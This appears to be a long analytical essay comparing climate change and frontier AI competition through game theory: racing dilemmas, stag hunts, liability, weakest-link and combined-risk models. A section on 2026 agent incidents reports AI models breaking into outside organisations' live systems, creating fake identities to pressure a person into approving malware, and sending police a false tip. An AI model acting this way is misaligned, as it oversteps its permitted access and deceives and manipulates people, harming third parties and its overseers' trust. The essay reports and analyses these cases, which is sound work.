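In the abatement game, every cut costs money, but many cuts in electricity generation now save money. The relevant cost, *c*, is how much more a clean choice costs than a dirty one. If *c* falls from 10 to 1 in the ten-country game, cutting becomes the dominant strategy, because each country gains 2 from its own cut, more than the cut costs. If *c* falls below zero, buyers save money by choosing the clean option, even if they care nothing about the climate.

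Solar power is now cheaper than power from new fossil fuel plants in many places. The International Renewable Energy Agency reported in July 2025 that 91 per cent of the large-scale renewable power capacity added in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could. Solar power was 41 per cent cheaper on average.

Panels produce nothing at night, so the cost of batteries matters almost as much as the cost of panels. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of battery packs for grid storage at $70 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, 45 per cent less than the year before. Ember, an energy research group, estimated in late 2025 that storing half of a solar farm's daily output for use after dark would raise the cost of its power from $43 to about $76 per megawatt-hour. That is close to the price of power from many new gas and coal plants.

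Buyers have turned to solar power without waiting for a treaty. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, and many went to households, farms and factories that wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Ember found that growth in solar generation met 83 per cent of the growth in electricity demand worldwide in the first half of 2025.

Making solar panels and batteries cheap took public spending that the commons model would not predict. Prices fell as manufacturers made more of them, so the governments that subsidised early buyers, including Germany's, helped to lower the price for everyone. Later buyers in Pakistan benefited from the lower prices without having paid for the subsidies.

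Even when solar power is cheap, some people lose from the shift to clean energy. A coal plant that is already running needs to recover only its fuel and operating costs, so it can often undercut a new solar farm with batteries. Closing the plant early destroys part of its owners' investment, so they have good reason to resist. Where clean power displaces coal or oil, the fuel's price may fall and others may burn more of it as a result, which is a form of leakage. Global greenhouse gas emissions still reached a record in 2025.

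### Which emissions fit the model

The commons model fits best for products such as cement, some kinds of steel and long flights, where a clean alternative still costs much more and gives the buyer nothing extra. A steelmaker that pays more to avoid emissions sells the same steel, and nearly all the benefit goes to people in other countries. A government that imposes this cost alone may also lose its steel industry to another country. Barrett's arithmetic applies fairly strongly to these industries.

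The tragedy of the commons is a poor model for new power stations, where the obstacles to cutting emissions are more often the price of borrowing, the state of the grid and the influence of fossil fuel companies. Closing existing coal plants partly fits the model, because it harms identifiable owners and workers at home while much of the benefit goes abroad.

Individual behaviour may resemble a stag hunt more than a tragedy of the commons. Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni (2025) argue in their research review, *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?*, that cooperation can sustain itself when people judge correctly what others do and expect of them. People who underestimate their neighbours' willingness to act may do too little themselves, so accurate information could help even if costs stay the same.

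How closely AI resembles climate change therefore depends on which emissions are compared. Careful AI development resembles low-carbon cement if the developer pays for it and others get most of the benefit, but it resembles solar power if customers prefer the safer product and will pay for it.

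## Is frontier AI a tragedy of the commons?

Carbon emitters use up the atmosphere's remaining room for CO2. It is much less clear what resource frontier AI developers would be using up.

### Looking for the pasture

Chips and electricity can run short, but their owners can turn buyers away, which makes them private goods. Much of the text used for training is open to anyone, and any number of models can learn from the same page without using it up. Public trust is closer to a commons. An accident with one company's model may make people wary of every company's models, so a careless developer can use up trust that careful ones earned. Losing that trust would mainly hurt the industry, though, and most fears about AI concern much worse harms.

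The best candidate for a commons in frontier AI is the world's margin of safety. Suppose that every release of a new model carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through 100 releases unharmed is then about 37 per cent (0.99^100), but each release that goes well leaves the odds for the next one unchanged. Developers may even improve those odds by learning from earlier releases. A tonne of CO2, by contrast, stays in the air and leaves less room for the next one. Open-weight models are more like CO2, because their copies stay in circulation and the danger from them can build up.

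LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, apply the idea of a tragedy of the commons to a dilemma over whether to follow ethical guidelines, although nobody in it depletes anything. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a paper from Oxford, starts instead from the idea of a public good. Safety fits that description well, since a developer that prevents a disaster spares everyone. But the description leaves out the competition between developers. A developer that skips a month of testing gains largely by taking customers, investors and staff from developers that did the tests, whereas a country that keeps burning coal saves money, most of it not at the expense of countries that stopped.

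Frontier AI is better described as a common hazard combined with rivalry. A common hazard is a risk of disaster that one actor's conduct creates for all actors, including itself. Rivalry means that part of one developer's gain is another's loss. If all ten of Hardin's herdsmen add a cow, each still has an extra cow, but if every developer hurries, the advantages cancel out and the added danger remains.

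### Why careful companies might still race

Askell and colleagues argue that a company certain to be first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators gave it reason to, while a company with rivals spends less. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut their testing too. They end up in roughly the same places as if all had stayed careful, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it.

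Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not abandon safety testing. Askell and colleagues attribute this mainly to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together make it hard for competition to push safety below a certain level. They thought this level was much lower for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge the safety of a neural network when even its makers struggle to explain its decisions, and because few laws dealt specifically with AI in 2019.

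The public often gains when companies fail to cooperate. A price war is a collective-action problem for the sellers, for example, but shoppers benefit from it. A race that lowers safety, by contrast, harms outsiders as well as the companies. Companies could agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else.

They left open whether competition in AI would become a collective-action problem, and how bad it would be. They expected it to be worse if the front-runners were close together, because a company would then gain more by cheating. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports Anthropic's view that the main American developers are now often only a few months apart.

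The philosopher Tim Juvshik compared AI with climate change in his 2023 article *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. Thousands of researchers and technology leaders had just signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik argued that a company that ignored such a pause would get ahead and later share in the benefits of the safer methods the others had developed. Similarly, he argued, if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue theirs, and the risks would cross borders as greenhouse gases do. He concluded that only enforceable rules would work, and cited the voluntary Paris climate agreement as an example to avoid.

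His comparison needs two corrections. First, the public good is safety, not AI itself, which he compares to a subway that everyone wants and nobody wants to pay for. AI is closer to a club good, because a developer can refuse service to anyone who does not pay. Second, "free-riding" understates the harm to careful developers. A developer that ignores a pause takes business from those that observe it, whereas a fare dodger hardly affects paying passengers.

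### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If both are careful, each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 90 and its rival earns 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each earns 50. Racing also risks a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The probability of disaster is *p* if one developer races and *q*, which is higher, if both do.

On average, a developer earns 90 × (1 − *p*) by racing alone, 10 × (1 − *p*) by staying careful while the rival races, and 50 × (1 − *q*) when both race. The table gives one developer's average earnings at two levels of danger.

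| | *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival is careful | 81 | 45 |
| It is careful, the rival races | 9 | 5 |
| Both race | 40 | 20 |

At the lower level of danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing earns a developer 81 instead of 50 if its rival is careful, and 40 instead of 9 if its rival races. Both therefore race and average 40 each, though each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. At the higher level, the game is a stag hunt. A developer that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too, because racing would earn it 45 instead of 50. If it expects its rival to race, it does better to race too, earning 20 instead of 5.

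The change comes when 90 × (1 − *p*) equals 50, which is at a *p* of about 0.44. Above that, a developer gains nothing by racing alone.

Cooperation is still hard past that point. Let *r* be the probability that the rival is careful. At *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, being careful is worth 5 + 45*r* and racing is worth 20 + 25*r*, so a developer should be careful only if *r* is above 75 per cent. The stag hunters described earlier needed a probability of only one third. At *p* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, just past the turning point, the developer would have to be 97 per cent sure. Even when the danger is high enough to make restraint possible, both developers can therefore still race because they do not trust each other.

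If joining the race is dangerous enough, mistrust no longer leads developers to race. Suppose *p* is still 0.5, but a second racer raises the chance of disaster to 95 per cent. Joining would then earn 2.5 and staying out would earn 5, so each developer would be careful whatever the other did.

### Do developers carry the risk themselves?

In this example, a disaster ruins the developer that caused it along with everyone else. Askell and colleagues noted that a company would not see such a disaster as harming only others, although it might still give the risk too little weight. Others think this shared risk removes most of the conflict between private and public interests.

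*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) argues against rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the smartest people in essentially every field and works much faster and more cheaply. The essay suggests that everyone might privately think the race is madness and still not want to be the one who holds back. Matthew Barnett disagreed in a May 2025 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, so they cannot pass the harm to others as a factory does when it dumps waste in a river. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everybody, whichever company finished first.

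Barnett drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner weighs faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction and stops when further growth is no longer worth the danger. On this account, companies press ahead because they expect less danger or more benefit than their critics do, not because a collective-action problem forces them to act against their own wishes.

Jones's model, however, is for working out how much risk a single planner should take, and it gives no reason to think that rival companies would settle on the same amount. A disaster would ruin both developers in the example, yet at *p* = 0.1 they still race. When one is racing, the other already faces a 10 per cent chance of ruin, so it weighs only the added risk against a rise in earnings from 10 to 50. It would join even if that raised the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. With more developers, each could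 add a little to the existing danger and regard its own contribution as small.

Barnett's other point, that the benefits are widely shared, is stronger. If racing alone earned 55 instead of 90 and left the rival 45 instead of 10, then at *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, a developer facing a careful rival would earn 49.5 by racing and 50 by being careful. Facing a racing rival, it would earn 40 by racing and 40.5 by being careful. Both developers would then be careful without any agreement. The dispute depends mostly on how much a company gains by being ahead, and Barnett granted that a small lead could decide whether a company makes a fortune or goes bankrupt. He doubted only that this pushed companies far from the pace that would be best for everyone.

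Barnett also proposed a test in 2025. If developers would rather slow down together and race only because they must, they should be lobbying for rules that slow everyone. He knew of no such lobbying at the time. On 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put off a major training run by at least six weeks and called for a federal law to bind all developers. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own within hours. By Barnett's test, this counts against his view, although a leading company may have other reasons for wanting rules that its rivals must also follow.

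### When rivals disagree about the danger

The two developers may disagree about *p*. Suppose a cautious one puts the probabilities at 0.5 and 0.6, and a confident one puts them at 0.1 and 0.2. The confident developer expects to do better by racing whatever its rival does, so it races. The cautious one would prefer to be careful if its rival were careful too, but it can see that its rival will race. It then expects 20 from racing and 5 from holding back, so it also races, even though it believes the race will probably end in disaster.

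A promise from the cautious developer to be careful would change nothing, because its confident rival would race against a careful company anyway. Evidence that raises the confident developer's estimate of *p* above 0.44 could help. Until then, one optimistic developer is enough to start the race, and the others will join it however pessimistic they are.

Disagreement also makes it harder for a government to correct the incentives with a tax. In the example, a developer that puts *p* at 0.1 expects to gain 31 by racing against a careful rival, so only a tax above 31 would stop it. One that puts *p* at 0.4 expects to gain 4, so a tax of 5 would be enough. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that Pigouvian taxes, which equal the harm an activity does to others, miss the best outcome when developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the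 regulator cannot observe them. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether a system may go straight to release or must undergo a controlled trial, and then use the trial results to approve or withdraw it. Rivals who see the same results would also have less room to disagree about *p*.

### When outsiders bear most of the harm

Many possible AI disasters would not ruin the developer. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals in another country, the company might lose a lawsuit and some customers, while others lost far more. The next table keeps *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.6 and varies how much the developers keep after a disaster.

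| | They keep nothing | They keep half | They keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It races, the rival is careful | 45 | 67.5 | 90 |
| It is careful, the rival races | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Both race | 20 | 35 | 50 |

If the developers keep half, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and racing alone is worthwhile until *p* reaches about 0.89. If they keep everything, each still does best by racing, but they earn 50 each whether both race or both hold back, so they no longer have a collective-action problem and a treaty between them would benefit neither. The conflict is then between the developers and the public, as with a polluting factory, and the public has to rely on the law for a remedy.

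Liability law is one such remedy, but it works only up to the amount a company can pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) and Lawfare have both published a proposal to address this limit, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. According to the proposal, which cites an estimate that the Covid pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, someone might use AI to spread a more destructive virus. No single company could pay for that much damage, so none has to take all of it into account. Under the proposal, frontier developers would be jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay, much as American insurers cover one another's unpaid claims through state guaranty associations.

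Such a rule would make one company's disaster expensive for its rivals, which would give them a reason to watch that company. In the table, the rule would move the developers from the right-hand column towards the left, but not all the way if the damage exceeded what the whole industry could pay. Even in the far-left column, they would be in a stag hunt and would still need to trust one another.

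The example has so far left out what outsiders can gain from speed. Suppose that when one developer races, the public gains 1,000 in earlier medicines and higher incomes if all goes well, and loses 1,000 in a disaster. If we include the developers' own losses, the gamble is worth taking for society up to a *p* of about 0.48. That is close to the 0.44 at which a developer that would lose everything stops wanting to race alone, so the developer's interest would roughly match the public's, much as Barnett supposes. If the public's gain is only 20 and its loss is still 1,000, society's limit drops to 0.018, but the developer would go on racing at risks up to 25 times as high.

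### A permanent dilemma?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that AI is a harder problem than climate change because it never gets easier. The essay classes overfishing and climate change as prisoner's dilemmas that turn into stag hunts over time. As damage builds up, the reward for cheating shrinks, and countries that deal with one another for decades can punish those that cheat. The essay argues that AGI would not follow this pattern because AI capability does not run down with use, the first to build AGI might win permanently in a single round, and nobody can see a rival's safety work failing the way they can see that fish have disappeared.

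The payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), for the first player, the second player and humanity in that order.

| | Second player restrains itself | Second player races |
|---|---|---|
| **First player restrains itself** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **First player races** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

The essay's tables for AGI and short-term climate change describe the same game. In the AGI table, each player ranks racing alone above joint restraint, while humanity ranks joint restraint first. The essay treats this gap as a special feature of AGI, but the climate table differs only in giving humanity 3 for joint restraint. That is still humanity's best result, and the scores only rank outcomes. The claimed difference between AI and climate therefore depends entirely on whether the game changes with time.

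The essay is too hopeful about climate. Nobody profits from an overfished sea, but a coal plant generates about as much electricity in a warmer world as in a cooler one, so warming does little to reduce the reward for burning coal. Cheap solar panels have reduced that reward, but warming did not make them cheap. Worse damage also does not reliably lead to wider cooperation. In Barrett's ten-country game, it shrank the group of countries that kept cooperating.

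The reasons for thinking AGI is different are also weaker than they seem. Developers have so far competed over many rounds, releasing a new model every few months. Askell and colleagues thought that AI might remain a perpetual race, in which companies can respond to one another's conduct, and that only very rapid progress would turn it into something like a single round. The dangers are also partly visible. Dima reports that since July 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, and some models got into outside websites. Such incidents are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but rivals and governments can see them.

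The essay also contains a good objection to its own thesis. The prize for racing goes only to a developer that keeps control of what it builds, and hurrying makes that less likely. If developers came to believe this, the dilemma would start to turn into a stag hunt, as the two-developer game does when *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5. As the essay acknowledges, beliefs about the prize drive the race even if they are wrong, so escaping the dilemma depends on evidence and persuasion.

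### Putting a number on it

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, tries to measure how much harder AI is to govern than other problems. Its Tragedy Index rates a problem on five conditions: how many actors there are, how much harm each does to the others, how much an actor gains by cheating, how much everyone would gain from joint restraint, and how hard it is to enforce. Low counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. The index is the fifth root of the five numbers' product.

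| | Actors | Harm to others | Reward for cheating | Gain from joint restraint | Enforcement difficulty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Highly advanced AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| The same, with few actors | Low | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 1,585 |

The first two rows are Dasdan's. He says that AI faces "orders-of-magnitude" greater difficulty than climate change, but an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and his figures differ by a factor of four. Moving one condition up a step in his formula multiplies the index by only about 1.6, so large gaps are hard to produce. AI is two steps above climate change on the reward for cheating and one step above it on enforcement.

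The rating for the number of actors is the least convincing of the five. Dasdan gives AI the same high rating as climate change by counting universities, nations and open-source communities along with the companies. Yet he defines low as a few actors with stable identities, and rates the nuclear powers low. Five to ten frontier developers fit that definition better than his definition of high, which he illustrates with hundreds of nations and countless firms. If AI is rated low instead, its index falls to 1,585, one step above climate change.

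Those figures are for AI at or beyond human level. For today's competition, in which a company that falls behind can survive, Dasdan lowers two ratings from "extreme" to "high" and reports an index of about 1,000, but his formula gives 1,585 for those ratings. If the number of actors is rated as few, the formula gives 631, which puts today's AI below climate change. Because changing one rating reverses the ranking, the index, which Dasdan calls a heuristic, cannot settle which problem is harder.

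Two of Dasdan's extreme ratings also conflict. To show that even a likely winner would prefer joint restraint, he argues that the winner of a race would probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning would be worse than gaining nothing. But then racing against a careful rival is not advantageous, and his condition that cheating is always advantageous fails. Under his rule, a failed condition scores 0 and reduces the whole index to 0. He acknowledges that developers may ignore the danger, and in that case he lowers both ratings.

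In the two-developer game, both conditions depend on the same probability, *p*. At *p* = 0.1, a developer gains 31 by racing against a careful rival, and joint restraint is worth only 10 more to each than a race. At *p* = 0.5, a developer loses 5 by racing against a careful rival, and joint restraint is worth 30 more to each than a race. A greater shared danger makes restraint more valuable and cheating less tempting. Both ratings can be extreme only if the prize for winning is so large that a developer would accept a high chance of ruin to get it.

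## Whose effort counts: everyone's, the weakest actor's or the best one's?

In the two-developer game, a second racer was assumed to raise the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 per cent in one version and from 50 to 60 per cent in the other. How much danger a second racer adds depends on how separate actors' efforts combine into the safety they all share.

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the contributions of *n* actors, and let *X* be the amount of the good that everyone receives.

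- Aggregate effort: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- Weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- Best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If the strength of the city's wall depends on all the work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If the attackers can climb over at the lowest point, only the lowest stretch counts. If the city has several walls, only the highest counts. Suppose that five builders contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of work. The effort that counts is then 20 units under the first rule, 1 under the second and 10 under the third.

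| | What the city gets | If the smallest contributor adds 1 | If the largest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best shot | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In 2007, Barrett's *Why cooperate?* applied the same distinction to countries. Slowing climate change takes the combined efforts of many states. Eradicating polio takes an effort from every state, because the virus can spread again from any country that fails. A single capable state could build a system to deflect an asteroid.

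### What each rule does to incentives

When the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort, actors are tempted to free-ride, as in the ten-country abatement game, where a cut cost a country 10 and brought it only 2. In Varian's model, the actor with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Total effort falls further short of what would be best for the group as the number of actors grows, because each new actor raises the best amount but not the amount that self-interested actors contribute.

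When the outcome depends on the weakest actor, the actors need assurance about one another's efforts. Suppose that five households on an island each maintain a stretch of dyke. A metre of height costs a household 3, and each metre of the lowest stretch is worth 5 to every household. If the other four have built 2 metres, the fifth earns 4 by building 2 metres, 2 by building only 1 and 1 by building 3. It therefore does best to match the others, and this is true whatever height they have built. All five may settle at 4 metres and earn 8 each, or at zero and earn nothing. As in the stag hunt, each household will do its part if it trusts the others to do theirs.

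Differences between the households make the problem harder. If a metre costs one poor household 6, it builds nothing, and every other stretch becomes useless. The other four each gain 2 from every metre once the dyke is complete, so they would gain by paying the poor household the 1 per metre that it lacks. Anomaly (2009), in his review of *Why Cooperate?*, similarly concludes that each state has a reason to support the development and stability of all the others.

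In a best-shot problem, everyone may wait for someone else to act. Suppose any of five countries could deflect an asteroid at a cost of 10, and the asteroid would otherwise do 30 of damage to each of them. A country that expects nobody else to act ends up 20 better off by launching a mission. A country that expects another to act is safe either way, so it saves 10 by waiting. If the countries cannot communicate, and all launch with the same probability in equilibrium, that probability is 24 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance that nobody launches. With only two capable countries, that chance falls to 11 per cent. If the mission cost 60, no country would pay for it alone, although the five together would be 90 better off.

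Hirshleifer concluded that self-interested people come closer to the best outcome when the result depends on the weakest effort (weakest link) than when it depends on total effort, and fall furthest short when it depends on the best effort (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly supported the theory. But their players moved one after another, and Varian shows that taking turns removes the need for trust in a weakest-link game. The first household to build its stretch of a dike knows that the others will see it and match it. Rivals who work in secret don't have this assurance.

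### Climate measures

Cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort problem, because a tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it comes from. A small country therefore can't spoil the result on its own. Anomaly's examples are Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to matter.

Solar geoengineering is closer to a best shot. It would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and one country with enough aircraft could do it for everyone. But countries may not want the same amount of cooling. Suppose three countries want none, one wants half a degree and one wants a full degree. The last can act alone and impose a full degree on the others. Economists call this the free-driver problem. A geoengineering treaty would have to restrain the country that wants the most cooling, unlike an asteroid treaty, which would have to get one country to act.

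An invention such as a better battery is also close to a best shot, since every manufacturer can use the best design if its owner shares it. Solar panels became cheap partly through aggregate effort, because manufacturers learned from the whole industry's accumulated output. A good invention can also make free-riding less tempting. Anomaly argues that the ozone treaty was easier to agree on than the Kyoto Protocol partly because the chemicals it restricted had cheap and effective substitutes, while clean energy still cost much more than fossil fuels when he wrote.

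### AI measures

Published safety research is the nearest thing in AI to a best shot, because one laboratory's discovery can help every developer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, whose sixteen authors include researchers at British, American and Chinese institutions, gives the example of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what its designers specified. Each laboratory is tempted to wait for another to do the work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes safety research as having large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, which is the usual argument for public grants. It also suggests that governments could require developers to buy insurance from a company the developers jointly own, which would in effect make them share the cost of safety research.

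A discovery protects people only where developers use it, so at this stage the weakest developer matters more than the best one. If four models refuse a criminal's request but a fifth helps, the four refusals achieve little. Restraint in building more capable models can work in the same way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to advance capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race). Safety measures advance at a fixed speed in between. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm has got ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If safety advances by 0.4 a year and one firm races at full speed for two years, that firm ends up 1.2 ahead of safety, whether its rival races or pauses. Pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety measures can keep up, therefore works in this model only if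 both firms do it.

Whether a second actor adds to a danger or merely shares in it can change the game. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, a 2026 paper, imagines two players who can each press a button that sets AI systems to improving AI systems. Its results follow if pressing adds 1 to a player's own payoff and the danger from one press subtracts *r* from both players' payoffs. Suppose first that a second press doubles the danger. At *r* = 3/4, pressing makes a player 1/4 better off whatever the other does, but if both press, each ends at −1/2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At *r* = 1/4, both players gain if both press. At *r* = 3/2, pressing hurts even a player who does it alone, so neither does.

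If the second press adds no danger, the game at *r* = 3/2 is a stag hunt. Pressing alone still costs a player 1/2, so two players who trust each other don't press. But if one has already pressed, the other gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by pressing too. The paper suggests that not pressing should be the default, but with these payoffs a player does better to press unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will not. When safety depends on the weakest actor, joint restraint is stable, but a developer that expects others to race has a reason to join them.

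### When separate risks combine

Many AI risks probably fall between aggregate effort and a weakest link. If each developer might cause a disaster independently of the others, everyone is safe only if all of them avoid one. The combined risk is then one minus the product of their separate chances of avoiding disaster:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ)

Here *r*₁ is the first developer's chance of causing a disaster over some period, and so on. Five developers with a 2 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one of them raises its risk to 10 per cent, the combined risk becomes 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or 17.0 per cent. If the four careful developers then eliminated their own risk entirely, the combined risk would fall only to 10 per cent. Persuading the careless one to return to 2 per cent would lower it slightly more, to 9.6 per cent.

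In the next table, a new safety method cuts a developer's risk from 10 to 2 per cent, and some of the five developers adopt it. The table compares independent risks with two extremes. If the same events would cause every developer to fail, the combined risk equals that of the riskiest developer, which makes safety a weakest-link problem. If no two developers could fail in the same period, the combined risk is the sum of the separate risks.

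| Developers using the method | Same events trip up all | Independent risks | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 41.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 35.7% | 42% |
| 2 | 10% | 30.0% | 34% |
| 3 | 10% | 23.8% | 26% |
| 4 | 10% | 17.0% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.6% | 10% |

Independent risks behave much more like aggregate effort than a weakest link. The first four developers to adopt the method cut the danger from 41 to 17 per cent even if the fifth never joins, whereas with a true weakest link they would achieve nothing. Each adopter also reduces the danger slightly more than the one before, from 5.2 percentage points for the first to 7.4 for the last. The increase is too small to remove the temptation to free-ride, since a developer pays for its own precautions and everyone shares the benefit.

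More developers mean more danger even if all are equally careful. Twenty developers with a 2 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 33 per cent. A larger group is also more likely to include a careless member. If one developer in ten is careless, a group of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one.

### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026 several of them affected people and organisations unconnected to their developers. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into a start-up's systems during testing. In October, according to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records.

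The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes other cases. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

In each case the harm began with one developer's agents, and other companies' precautions could not have stopped it at the source. This fits the idea of separate risks that add up. Some of the companies responsible were leading developers, so the weakest link may sometimes be a badly run test at a company that takes safety seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better research will not be enough without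 stronger incentives to use it. The problem in those cases was adoption, which a best shot in research could not solve because each developer has to adopt the methods itself.

The incidents are weaker evidence about catastrophe. Some did no lasting damage. In one, the police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. The count also depends on what companies find and choose to disclose, so a developer that looked less carefully or kept quiet would appear safer. None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions until AI companies reported them.

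### Safety work that also advances capabilities

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* describes a "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work, such as testing, incident planning and shutdown mechanisms, does little to make models more capable, but other work improves both safety and capability. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, and methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check may do the same. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and became a standard way to build commercial chatbots.

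This makes published research a less reliable best shot. Suppose publishing a method cuts each of five developers' risks from 2 to 1.5 per cent. Their combined risk falls from 9.6 to 7.3 per cent. But if the method also lets a sixth developer build dangerous systems, with a risk of 10 per cent, the total rises to 16.6 per cent. A developer may also refuse to publish because the method would help its rivals compete, and give the danger of spreading capabilities as an excuse. Companies may also present ordinary product improvements as safety research, which the Oxford paper calls "safety-washing". The paper suggests sharing sensitive methods through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing only part of them.

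The paper also warns that if safety is called a global public good, and so seen as everyone's job, the few companies and states that create most of the danger may do less. The combined-risk calculation helps here by separating those who benefit from those who must act. Everyone gains when the careless developer lowers its risk from 10 to 2 per cent, but only that developer can make the change.

Countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own development, much as poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their growth. If their safeguards are a weak link, richer countries have the same reason to pay for them as the islanders had to pay for the poor household's dyke. The paper favours building international rules up from national ones, as happened with aviation and nuclear safety. That approach works for companies whose governments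 can inspect them, but it works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can copy across a border soon after release.

### Can careful developers make up for careless ones?

AI safety is a weakest-link problem only if nobody can contain the harm that a careless developer causes. Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide defence against extinction risks into prevention, response before the damage becomes global, and the resilience of the people affected. Suppose that prevention fails 17 per cent of the time, as it does when one developer in five is careless. If the response then fails half the time, and people fail to withstand one in ten of the remaining disasters, the chance of extinction is 0.17 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.85 per cent. Cutting the response's failure rate from a half to a quarter would lower this to 0.42 per cent. Making the careless developer careful would lower it to 0.48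 per cent, so improving the response would reduce the risk slightly more.

Much of that defence depends on aggregate effort. Each hospital that repairs its software and each laboratory that watches for new diseases adds some protection, though within a hospital one neglected computer may let an attacker in.

In Varian's model of attack and defence, each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value of what is at stake, and the side with the lower ratio of cost to value has the advantage. Suppose a hospital's computer system is worth 100 to the hospital, breaking it is worth 20 to an attacker, and a unit of effort costs either side 1. The hospital's ratio is 0.01 and the attacker's is 0.05, so the attacker gives up. If a careless developer's AI model cuts the attacker's costs to a tenth, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.005. The hospital must then defend itself as hard as it can,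 and the attacks continue. If a careful developer's AI model cuts the hospital's costs to a tenth as well, the hospital's ratio falls to 0.001 and the attacker gives up again.

Some defenders were not keeping up in 2026. India's cybersecurity agency also found criminals using freely available AI tools to break into systems for money. Attacks that had once taken days took a few hours, and criminals returned within days to victims that had not cleaned up thoroughly. One developer's failure to prevent misuse can be enough to harm organisations like these, whatever other developers do.

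The balance could change as defenders adopt the same tools. If the newest models can find software flaws a year before freely available ones can, careful developers can give defenders a year to repair them. This head start helps less against biological attacks, because engineers can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop and make, and people have to agree to take it. Safety from engineered viruses therefore depends more on the weakest actor than safety from attacks on computers does.

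Liability law also affects how hard people defend themselves. If a careless developer had to compensate a hospital in full for every attack, the hospital would have little reason to protect its own systems. Varian shows that when safety depends on the weakest of several parties, courts do better to set a standard of care and hold liable those who fall below it.

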